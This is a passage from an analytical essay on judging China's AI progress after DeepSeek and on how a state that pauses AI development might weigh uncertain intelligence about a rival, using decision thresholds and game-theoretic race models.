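A similar calculation in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicted about 2.5 million hours of chip time, close to what DeepSeek reported. The match shows that the company's numbers are consistent with one another, but not that they are true. Outsiders can check the size of the model but, as Amodei noted, not how much data DeepSeek used.

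If the numbers are right, V3 took little computing power to train, even on a fair comparison. Meta had used about eleven times as many chip hours (30.84 million), on better chips, to train Llama 3.1 405B, which *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) rates as no better than V3.

### Was V3 on trend?

Amodei argued that V3 was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet roughly a year before V3, for a few tens of millions of dollars. He judged V3 to be about as capable as Claude would have been with half the training budget. A model like V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as Claude, or $5 million if Claude cost $40 million.

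The argument depends heavily on the fourfold rate, which Amodei called a guess. In 2020 his team estimated that better algorithms alone cut costs by a factor of about 1.7 a year. At that rate, the expected cost would be about $12 million, and V3 would be well ahead of the trend. Amodei had reasons to think progress had sped up since 2020, and his figure also included other savings. But he ran a competing company, wanted stronger chip export controls, and made the calculation only after V3 had appeared.

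Amodei's estimate of the lag is more convincing. He thought V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older. That gap is longer than the four months between o1 and R1, but both figures suggest an American lead of less than a year.

He said R1 arrived quickly because reasoning training was new. Companies had spent little on it, so several could catch up cheaply, but he expected this to end soon as spending grew. In 2026 most estimates still put the best Chinese or open-weight models about four to eight months behind, so the wider gap he expected had not clearly opened.

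### Who was surprised?

US stocks lost more than $1 trillion in value on 27 January 2025, and the Trump administration seemed as surprised as investors, according to *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025). Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 per cent. DeepSeek's R1 model was new, but the company had published the $5.6 million figure a month earlier, so investors were reacting late to public information. Many also misread what the figure covered.

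Members of Congress were sceptical but worried. Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the intelligence committee, asked whether DeepSeek was as powerful as it claimed, according to Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025). He also wanted to keep China from getting the most advanced American models.

It is harder to establish whether the intelligence agencies were surprised. An opinion article, The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, infers that they gave no clear warning, because senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said DeepSeek had surprised them. But the agencies' work is classified, and some Pentagon employees had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot by the autumn of 2024. Officials may also have received a warning and given it little attention.

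The article lists signs that analysts could have noticed, including admiring profiles in the Chinese press in 2023, a large office, and subsidies for computing power in DeepSeek's home city of Hangzhou. These signs showed that the company was serious, but not that it would soon match o1. Many Chinese companies had offices and subsidies, and DeepSeek's stand out largely because readers now know how well it did. DeepSeek's own technical reports were much better evidence. Fist testified to Congress that the company's research was public and that people already knew it relied on American chips.

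The Chinese government may have been surprised too. Alvin Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025. If so, spying on Chinese officials would have revealed little, and American agencies would have learned more by having engineers read the published papers. By contrast, the managers of the Soviet biological weapons program published nothing about its purpose.

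### The case that Americans overestimate China

Some American analysts see the fear of China's AI progress as a repeat of the bomber and missile gaps. RAND's *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (2023) listed an "artificial intelligence gap" among several feared Chinese leads, along with gaps in hypersonic missiles and cobalt. The title refers to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which American officials worry that the Soviets will have better mine shafts to shelter in after a nuclear war. The commentary warns against treating every Chinese advantage as a threat to American survival. Because it does not measure Chinese AI, it gives a reason to check claims of a Chinese lead but no evidence that they are false.

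Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, described to senators how such a gap might arise. In *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan* (2023), he said American and Chinese leaders were each convinced that the other country was rapidly developing military AI. He thought exaggerated claims and misunderstandings were making each side more suspicious and might push both to deploy unsafe systems. He rejected the idea that the United States had lost the race, because the Chinese military was having similar trouble using AI on a large scale, but he also said the United States could not risk slowing down. He was talking about military use, which can lag far behind the best models.

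Other critics argue that Americans have misread what China wants. Many people in Washington think the two countries are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. China's latest five-year plan mentions general AI only cautiously. The government has also not gathered the country's computing power into one large project, which a serious state effort to build AGI would probably require.

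This argument resembles the best criticism of the bomber forecasts, which is that American analysts assumed Soviet leaders wanted a force like America's. But public plans are weak evidence about secret ones. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons while expanding its program to make them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says only that China does not appear to be racing "at any rate in public".

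China's behaviour is better evidence, because it is harder to fake. After the United States allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, the Chinese government required companies to get permission to buy it. Graylin cites remarks by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, suggesting that Nvidia had sold none by the spring of 2026. A government that wanted the best model as soon as possible would probably have let its companies buy the chips. Beijing may still want to win a longer race with Chinese chips, so the restriction is stronger evidence against a sprint than against racing at all.

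Arbel and Tokson make a different objection, that AI development has no finish line. New methods spread quickly, as o1's did, so an American advance may help Chinese companies catch up. This would be a reason to doubt that a lead will last even if nobody had misjudged its size.

### The case that Americans underestimate China

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, concluded in March 2025 that the gap between American and Chinese AI had "narrowed significantly". In his view, even very strict export controls could not give the United States a lead of more than a year or two (Lim, 2025, *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have 'narrowed' AI gap with U.S*). Allen thought some of DeepSeek's methods were new and that American companies had found others independently. He also reported that Huawei had used shell companies to obtain from TSMC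 more than 2 million AI chip dies, the pieces of silicon that go into finished processors. If that is right, analysts who counted only chips made in China would have underestimated Huawei's supply.

Graylin goes further, putting the American lead at two to three months, down from earlier estimates of 12 to 14. His figure is lower than the main independent testers' estimates. He also notes that in April 2026 four of the six most used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, were Chinese. But developers also choose models on price, and Graylin writes that the Chinese ones cost about a tenth as much. Their popularity is good evidence that people find them useful, but much weaker evidence that they are close to the frontier.

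Claims about theft and smuggling can support either side. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, an April 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had copied American models through distillation, and reported that the company seemed to use tens of thousands of restricted Nvidia chips. If both findings are right, DeepSeek had more computing power than its published cost suggested, but less ability to make progress without American help.

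A year later, Mahmood (2026) told the same committee in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* that China's "ambitions outstrip its abilities". He accepted that China lagged by about seven months and argued that only copying could easily explain such a steady lag. This is weak evidence of copying, because the gap between the two countries' models has ranged from four to 14 months since 2023 and Chinese companies also learn from American work in other ways. Mahmood had firmer evidence of theft in one case. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing more than two thousand pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China.

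Most specialist estimates since 2025 put China's AI capabilities between a few months and a year behind those of the United States, and the evidence does not show that specialists have badly misjudged this lag. Americans are more likely to have overestimated how determined China is to reach AGI first and to have underestimated how much its companies could do with limited computing power.

### Who gains from each story

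Several American industries benefit from fear of China. According to Transformer, the data company Scale AI and the software company Palantir warned about Chinese AI while seeking Pentagon contracts. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

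The sceptics have interests too. Graylin spent 35 years building technology businesses in China for American companies. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also financed some of the research groups whose staff helped shape the chip controls, so the article's scepticism is hard to explain by its funding. Mahmood's employer, the America First Policy Institute, supports President Trump's AI agenda, which calls for American dominance but also depends on China looking dangerous.

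People with an interest in a claim can still be right, and Allen's or Amodei's figures can be checked against test results. Claims about what Chinese leaders intend are much harder to check, so a speaker's interests matter more in judging them.

### How China judges American progress

Much less is publicly known about how Chinese officials judge American AI. In 2017 they set a goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030, which suggests that they thought China was behind. DeepSeek's chief executive also described a disadvantage in 2024, saying that money had never been the company's problem but bans on advanced chips were.

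Some prominent Chinese scientists doubt that the American approach will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, argue that AGI would need a body that can act in the physical world. Officials who accept this view might worry less about American language models, and would underestimate the United States if the scientists are wrong.

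Chinese officials could also overestimate how aggressive American plans are. Soviet officers once took a speculative article in a US Army journal as a sign of official policy. American companies now advertise an "AI war" with China, and the American government uses similar language. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant said that the opening line of Trump's new AI Action Plan, about a race for "global dominance", made it harder to argue for safety rules in China.

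### Which policies depended on a judgement about China?

Few of the major policy decisions since 2022 would clearly have been different if officials had judged China's AI progress differently.

| Policy | Role of a judgement about China | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls, October 2022 | Large: officials feared China might reach powerful AI first | Wider rivalry over technology |
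| Repeal of Biden's AI order, January 2025 | None that DeepSeek could have prompted | Opposition to regulation |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Main public justification | Opposition to regulation, industry lobbying |
| Permission to sell H200 chips to China, December 2025 | Small | Nvidia's sales, wish to spread American technology |

The Biden administration's export controls are the policy most clearly linked to judgments about China's AI capabilities. They predated ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and some of the officials behind them believed that the first country to build AGI would gain lasting dominance. These officials would have had much less reason to restrict China's access to chips if they had thought it couldn't compete. But they were judging what China might do with the chips, so they did not need a precise estimate of how far behind it was.

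DeepSeek then gave both supporters and opponents of the controls a new argument. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called for stronger controls, and Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to end AI cooperation with China, according to the Washington Examiner's *DeepSeek arrival*. Critics replied that a Chinese company had come close to the frontier despite the controls. Amodei answered that DeepSeek had probably bought many of its chips before the United States banned them, and that smuggling could not supply the millions of chips he expected future models to need. DeepSeek's success showed that controls could not keep China from coming close to the frontier, but it did not show how close China would have come without them.

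Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety on 20 January 2025, his first day in office and the day DeepSeek released R1. He cannot have been responding to the model, but David Sacks, then his AI adviser, said that R1 showed Trump "was right to rescind the Biden EO".

The AI Action Plan, published that July under the title "Winning the Race", called for fewer regulations and faster construction of data centres, and its opening gives competition with China as the reason. Technology companies had been making the same argument since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that limits on facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Opponents of a California safety bill used it in 2024. They argued for light regulation whether they thought the American lead was large or small, so estimates of the lead probably had little effect on what they wanted, though fear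 of China may have helped them persuade others.

The decision to allow H200 sales to China suggests less alarm about Chinese progress, because an alarmed government would normally keep its best chips at home. Rendall and colleagues cite it as evidence that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. According to Transformer, several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near, and Sacks preferred having Chinese AI run on American chips to encouraging China to make its own. Nvidia, which stood to gain, argued for the same policy. The advisers' view of AI therefore mattered more to this decision than any new estimate of China's progress. However, the administration also tightened restrictions on the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

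### The threat assessment of March 2026

In their annual assessment of worldwide threats, published in March 2026, US intelligence agencies called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor" to the United States in the field, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). They gave AI much more prominence than in 2024 and 2025. They also warned that other powers' "robust progress" was challenging American advantages, and that China was using its talent, data and government funding to spread AI at home and abroad.

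These judgements are reasonable but too general to guide many decisions, because China could be the most capable competitor whether it was two months or two years behind. The emphasis on adoption is still useful, because armed forces take years to absorb new technology. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that this makes a lead of a few months mean almost nothing militarily. Graylin cites reports that the US military planned recent operations against Iran with a model that was 20 months old.

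The assessment covers foreign threats and does not compare the two countries. In 2023, Shanahan asked for regular assessments comparing American and Chinese AI, and the Cipher Brief article on DeepSeek repeated the request in 2025. Such comparisons would have helped officials see that R1 was consistent with a lead of several months.

### China in the dispute over slowing down

In September 2026 Amodei and others in the industry called for slower development of the most capable AI systems. Trump played down the calls. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so."

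Other members of his administration had already rejected a slowdown in similar terms. Vice President JD Vance worried that an American pause could leave people "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect control of AI systems.

Trump did not claim that China was ahead, and his refusal did not depend on how far behind it was. The United States had to protect its lead if it was far ahead and hurry if it was barely ahead. An official who draws the same conclusion whatever the lag will not change course because of a better estimate. Better estimates could still matter to officials who would accept a slowdown if they were confident that China would not overtake the United States.

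## How should a state that restrains its AI development act on uncertain estimates of rivals?

Suppose Sudland has stopped developing more capable AI, and its analysts report a 30 per cent chance that Norland is secretly training a model stronger than any Sudland has. If Sudland resumes development and the report is wrong, it gives up restraint for nothing and may start a race. If it holds back and the report is right, Norland may overtake it. Sudland's officials should decide how likely a secret program must be before they act, and they should do so before such a report arrives, because a frightened government will find it harder to weigh these risks.

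### When is an alarm worth acting on?

Let *F* be the harm from responding to a false alarm and *M* the harm from ignoring a real program. If the program is real with probability *p*, responding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F* and ignoring the alarm has an expected cost of *pM*. Sudland should respond when *pM* is larger than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If *F* is 30 and *M* is 70, Sudland should respond once the probability exceeds 0.3. If *F* is 70 and *M* is 30, it should wait until the probability exceeds 0.7. An estimate of 50 per cent would therefore justify a response in the first case but not in the second.

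*M* includes only harm that a response could prevent. If Norland is so far along that Sudland cannot catch up or stop it, Sudland loses little more by holding back, so even near-certainty that Norland has a program may not justify ending restraint.

How sure a state should be that its rival is racing before it races too can vary enormously with the assumptions. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that in a race to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, each state would prefer to hold back as long as its rival did too. In their illustrative payoffs, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. A state therefore loses 8 by racing when its rival holds back, and 1 by holding back when its rival races. With these numbers, it should hold back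 until it is about 89 per cent sure that its rival is racing.

Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a state would race. In this example, the United States believes it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. It also believes there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers that outcome as bad as losing control. The threshold here is only 10 per cent, so the United States races. The two examples differ mainly in how much a state loses by racing when it did not need to.

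*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. By that formula, a state always gains from developing AI, even if it is certain that its rival has stopped, so no estimate of the rival's progress would justify restraint. But the formula leaves out the danger from the AI itself, which is presumably why a state would have chosen restraint.

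### Smaller responses

Sudland has options between ignoring an alarm and abandoning restraint. It could ask for an inspection, protect its own models better, or get data centres ready without training anything in them. Suppose a limited response like this does 5 units of harm if the alarm is false. If the program is real, it reduces the harm from 70 units to 30.

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Cost if the program is real | Best choice when *p* is |
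|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 | Below 11% |
| Limited | 5 | 30 | 11% to 45% |
| End restraint | 30 | 0 | Above 45% |

The limited response lets Sudland start acting at 11 per cent and hold off drastic action until 45 per cent, instead of ending restraint at 30 per cent. Officials who worry about missing a program and those who worry about a false alarm therefore both have reason to want it.

But the response has to be reversible in practice. Eisenhower could cut B-52 production back after fears of a bomber gap faded, but Kennedy's missile buildup outlasted fears of a missile gap. Sudland could reduce this risk by giving every limited response an end date, so that officials who want to extend it have to justify it again with current evidence.

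Norland may also misread what Sudland is doing. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an article in the newsletter AI Prospects, warns that one state's reasonable hedging can look like aggression to another. If Sudland prepares its data centres because it wrongly suspects Norland of running a program, Norland could react by starting one. Requesting an inspection is less likely to cause this, so it is usually a better first step.

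### False alarms add up

A state that plans to hold back for years has to survive many chances to be wrong. If the probability of a false alarm that ends restraint is 5 per cent a year, and the years are independent, the probability of at least one in ten years is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

To keep the ten-year risk below 10 per cent, Sudland would have to reduce the yearly risk to about 1 per cent. If Norland is also holding back and each state has an independent 5 per cent risk every year, the chance that a false alarm leads at least one of them to abandon restraint within ten years is about 64 per cent.

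False alarms in different years are unlikely to be fully independent. American agencies repeated the same assumptions about Soviet bombers and missiles from one estimate to the next, so they were wrong several times in a row. If false alarms cluster like this, more decades will pass without any, but the decades that have them will tend to have several.

Sudland could require two independent methods to raise an alarm in the same year before ending restraint. If each method has a 5 per cent yearly chance of a false alarm, the risk of false alarms ending restraint falls to 0.25 per cent a year, or about 2.5 per cent over ten years. But if each has a 60 per cent chance of detecting a real program, the chance that both detect it is only 36 per cent. Sudland can avoid much of this problem by responding in a limited way to one alarm and ending restraint only after two.

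### Can knowing more about a rival make a race more dangerous?

In some races, Sudland would be less safe if it knew exactly how far Norland had got, according to a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

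A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. If *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the level of safety that is best for it, given what the others choose.

With two teams, the choice depends on what they know:

- If neither knows any capability, including its own, each chooses *s* = *μ*/(2*e*).
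- If each knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*).
- If both know everything, the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead in capability.

When a formula gives more than 1, the team chooses complete safety. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster for two sets of values.

| What the teams know | *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50% |
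| Their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

With public knowledge, a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. A team with private knowledge, which knows only its own capability, takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. Private knowledge is therefore usually safer when enmity is high. Public knowledge can be safer when enmity is lower and cutting precautions makes a large difference to who wins, as in the last column. In both columns, the teams are safest when they know neither team's capability.

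These results depend on the strong assumptions that the team with the highest score always wins, that only the winner's precautions matter, and that no team can stop or make an agreement. The model also treats information as either exact or missing, so no team is ever misled. Armstrong and colleagues therefore compared knowledge with ignorance, and their results do not suggest that Sudland would be safer believing a false alarm than knowing the truth.

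Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model of two states, a state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)),

where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.5, a state has a 62 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 1 and a 95 per cent chance if *m* is 6. They found that public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* was high. In the example they plotted, the switch came at about 6. In less decisive races, better information reduced the danger, because states that were far apart competed less and states that were close gained little by cutting precautions.

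Nobody knows the value of *m* for AI, and Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that it is difficult to quantify. They use the missile gap as an example of how hidden capabilities can lead a state to take risks. The case fits their model poorly, because the model assumes that states are right about the range of capabilities a rival might have, even though they do not know the actual level. American agencies in 1960 were wrong about the range, since the Soviet Union's four launchers were far below anything they considered likely.

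Neither model gives a state the option of holding back. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can stop at any time, and Fudenberg and Koh note that the model may also apply to countries. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and follow. If detection is slow enough, both may keep racing until disaster. But faster detection does not always help, because when the firms trust each other only moderately, it can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

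This suggests that a state practising restraint benefits more clearly from knowing whether a rival has stopped than from knowing exactly how close it is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly notes that uncertainty about who is ahead can make a moratorium stable in more cases. However, the evidence is only theoretical, and firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model cannot restart once they have stopped, whereas Sudland has most reason to fear a secret restart.

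### Which remedies would have caught the old errors?

A common proposal is to keep the people who estimate a rival's progress apart from those who build the state's own weapons or AI. This would have reduced the US Air Force's influence on the missile estimates. But it would not have prevented the false belief in a missile gap, because the CIA built no missiles and its forecasts were also far too high. Separation might have helped more in the Soviet Union, where the people running the biological weapons program used claims about American work to defend their own.

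*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) draws on interviews with experts about how to make a single US government AI project safer. It recommends separating the people who monitor the project's risks from those who manage the risks. It also recommends a division inside the project to track adversaries' AI progress. That division should be outside the project. Otherwise its analysts would have the same incentive as the Air Force's, since a threatening rival would help justify their employer's budget.

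In the American cases, some recorded dissents were right about Soviet bombers, Soviet missiles and Iraq's nuclear program, but officials could read them and do nothing. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel that must resolve concerns as well as report them, with a representative to speak for staff who want to remain anonymous. If such a channel had forced the CIA to answer the Energy Department's objections about the aluminium tubes, the agency would have had to compare the tubes with Iraq's rockets. The channel would not have helped with the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants, because no agency dissented.

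Several estimates can catch errors that one group shares if the estimates are independent. Suppose three teams each have a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. The chance that all three are wrong is 0.8 per cent if they use separate evidence, but it could still be 20 per cent if they all rely on the same defector. Separate estimates of Iraq's mobile weapons plants would probably all have repeated the defector Curveball's story, whereas a team without his account would have found almost nothing. In 1976, Team B's independent analysts used the agencies' own evidence and made new errors.

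Indicators agreed in advance would have been most useful in the missile gap case. To use them, analysts write down what a real program should have produced by a certain date and how far they will lower their estimate if it does not appear. When the Soviets carried out fewer missile tests in 1959 than the Hyland panel had expected, the panel only moved the date of the expected force, because nobody had settled what a shortfall would mean. With such a rule, the missing factory and launch sites should also have lowered the estimate sooner.

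This method would have done little to expose Biopreparat, which was designed to look civilian. A rival that knows the indicators can also avoid them, so analysts should choose ones that are hard to hide, such as the chips and electricity a large AI project needs. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that staff report dangerous capabilities well before they reach the level that would halt development. Sudland could apply the same principle to foreign programs, making limited responses to early signs and ending its restraint only if it sees much stronger ones.

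Inspections have the best record of correcting false alarms. Before the Iraq war, inspectors quickly undermined the claims about uranium and aluminium tubes. The Soviet biological weapons program might also have been harder to hide if the 1972 treaty had provided for inspections. But the inspectors' findings in Iraq did not stop the war, so a government has to agree beforehand to give inspectors time and take their results seriously.

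Katzke and Futerman argue that inspections need not be perfect, because a state only has to be confident enough that its rival is complying. This is convincing if the threshold for racing is an 89 per cent chance that the rival is cheating, but much less so if it is 10 per cent. They also cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare because monitoring strict enough to reassure one side may expose the other to attack. Saddam faced a version of this problem, because he feared looking weak to Iran.

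Katzke and Futerman think the problem would be manageable for superintelligence, because a project to build it would need the largest data centres, and states could keep these separate from the computers their armed forces use. They concede that inspection would be harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to use much less compute.

States can also exchange data voluntarily. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper from the research centre GovAI, describes a pact in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Whether such a pact can hold depends partly on how far behind the laggard is, so the leader still needs a reasonable estimate of that gap. An exchange of data would not have helped against the Soviet Union's lies about biological weapons unless inspectors could check the declarations.

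### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics say that AI has many civilian uses, is digital and hard to detect, and is progressing in fast and uncertain ways. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two differ, because it can show why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. For a state deciding how to respond to an alarm about a rival, the most important differences are how easily people can copy AI, how quickly it may improve, and how much a small lead is worth.

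A state that steals a trained AI model can run it as soon as it has enough chips, whereas a state that stole a bomber's design still had to build the aircraft. For people who think delay is too risky, this means that a rival could catch up from well behind almost overnight, and analysts might learn of it too late. A rival can also keep a new model to itself for some time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models an AI race in which others can observe a firm's internal progress only after a lag.

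But copying also makes a false alarm more harmful, because if Sudland resumes development when it wrongly fears Norland, Norland can steal the new models and methods. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that spies could wipe out much of a state's lead without stealing a complete model. Hatz describes a similar argument by the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. Ord concluded that even with security as strict as that at Los Alamos, the main wartime bomb laboratory, key ideas about AI would leak and rivals would stay close behind.

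A state that restrains its AI development can also slow a rival that relies on its discoveries. Restraint rarely had this effect with weapons, and Soviet bomber factories, for example, did not slow down when American ones did. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader that stops developing AI while a follower six months behind continues. The follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's discoveries, and this help fades as the gap closes. As a result, it takes 12 months to catch up, twice the original lag.

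A follower's catch-up time shrinks if both sides pause but keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a follower that cheats two years into the pause would catch up in 5.7 months. In Gan's main example, once the catch-up time falls below about 6.9 months, in month 19, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the countries gain from cooperating. The agreement could last until month 32 if monitoring cost half as much, but it could not work even at the start if monitoring cost twice as much.

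Gan's numbers are illustrative and depend heavily on how much the follower learns from the leader. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, even from the start. The numbers are still worrying because a large estimate of Soviet forces took six to eight months in Kent's time. If a similar estimate of a rival's AI program took as long, a cheating follower could catch up before analysts finished it.

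People who think delay is too risky conclude that Sudland would have to act on weak evidence rather than wait for confirmation. Those who fear false alarms can reply that rushed analysts make more mistakes. American intelligence agencies wrote the 2002 Iraq estimate within weeks and got most of it wrong. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests an emergency channel for AI warnings, modelled on an American system that, in its first year, cut the time for urgent intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Such a channel would speed up false reports like Curveball's as well as genuine warnings. A short deadline is a good reason to prepare limited responses in advance, but not to end restraint on the first report.

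The size of *M* depends most on whether a small lead would be decisive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He wanted the United States to stay well ahead so that it could later use part of its lead to make the technology safe. If he is right, a state that fails to detect a rival's program could lose its independence, and every month of restraint uses up some of the lead it would need later.

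Katzke and Futerman reply that a lead would be decisive only if the new AI improved military power extremely quickly and could defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. If progress were gradual, other states could keep up or intervene. They add that developers would be most likely to lose control of AI during a very rapid leap. Assuming such a leap therefore raises both *M* and *F*, because a state that races in response to a false alarm takes that risk needlessly. If both costs become ten times as large, the threshold does not change.

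Mistaken fear of a rival's decisive lead could also cause a war. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI systems the way analysts count aircraft or missiles, so two states could disagree about which was stronger and both expect to win. They doubt that China or the United States would attack the other's data centres, since both have nuclear weapons, but they do not rule it out. They also warn that complacent officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Such officials would be slow to act on any alarm, whether false or real.

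History gives some reason to doubt that a lead of a few months would be decisive. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and could not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. But an atomic bomb could not help its owner design a better one, whereas developers already use AI to speed up AI research. If the speedup becomes large enough, a six-month lead could grow instead of shrinking. Sudland would have to learn whether this will happen from research on AI, including research on its own models during the pause, because intelligence about Norland cannot settle the question.
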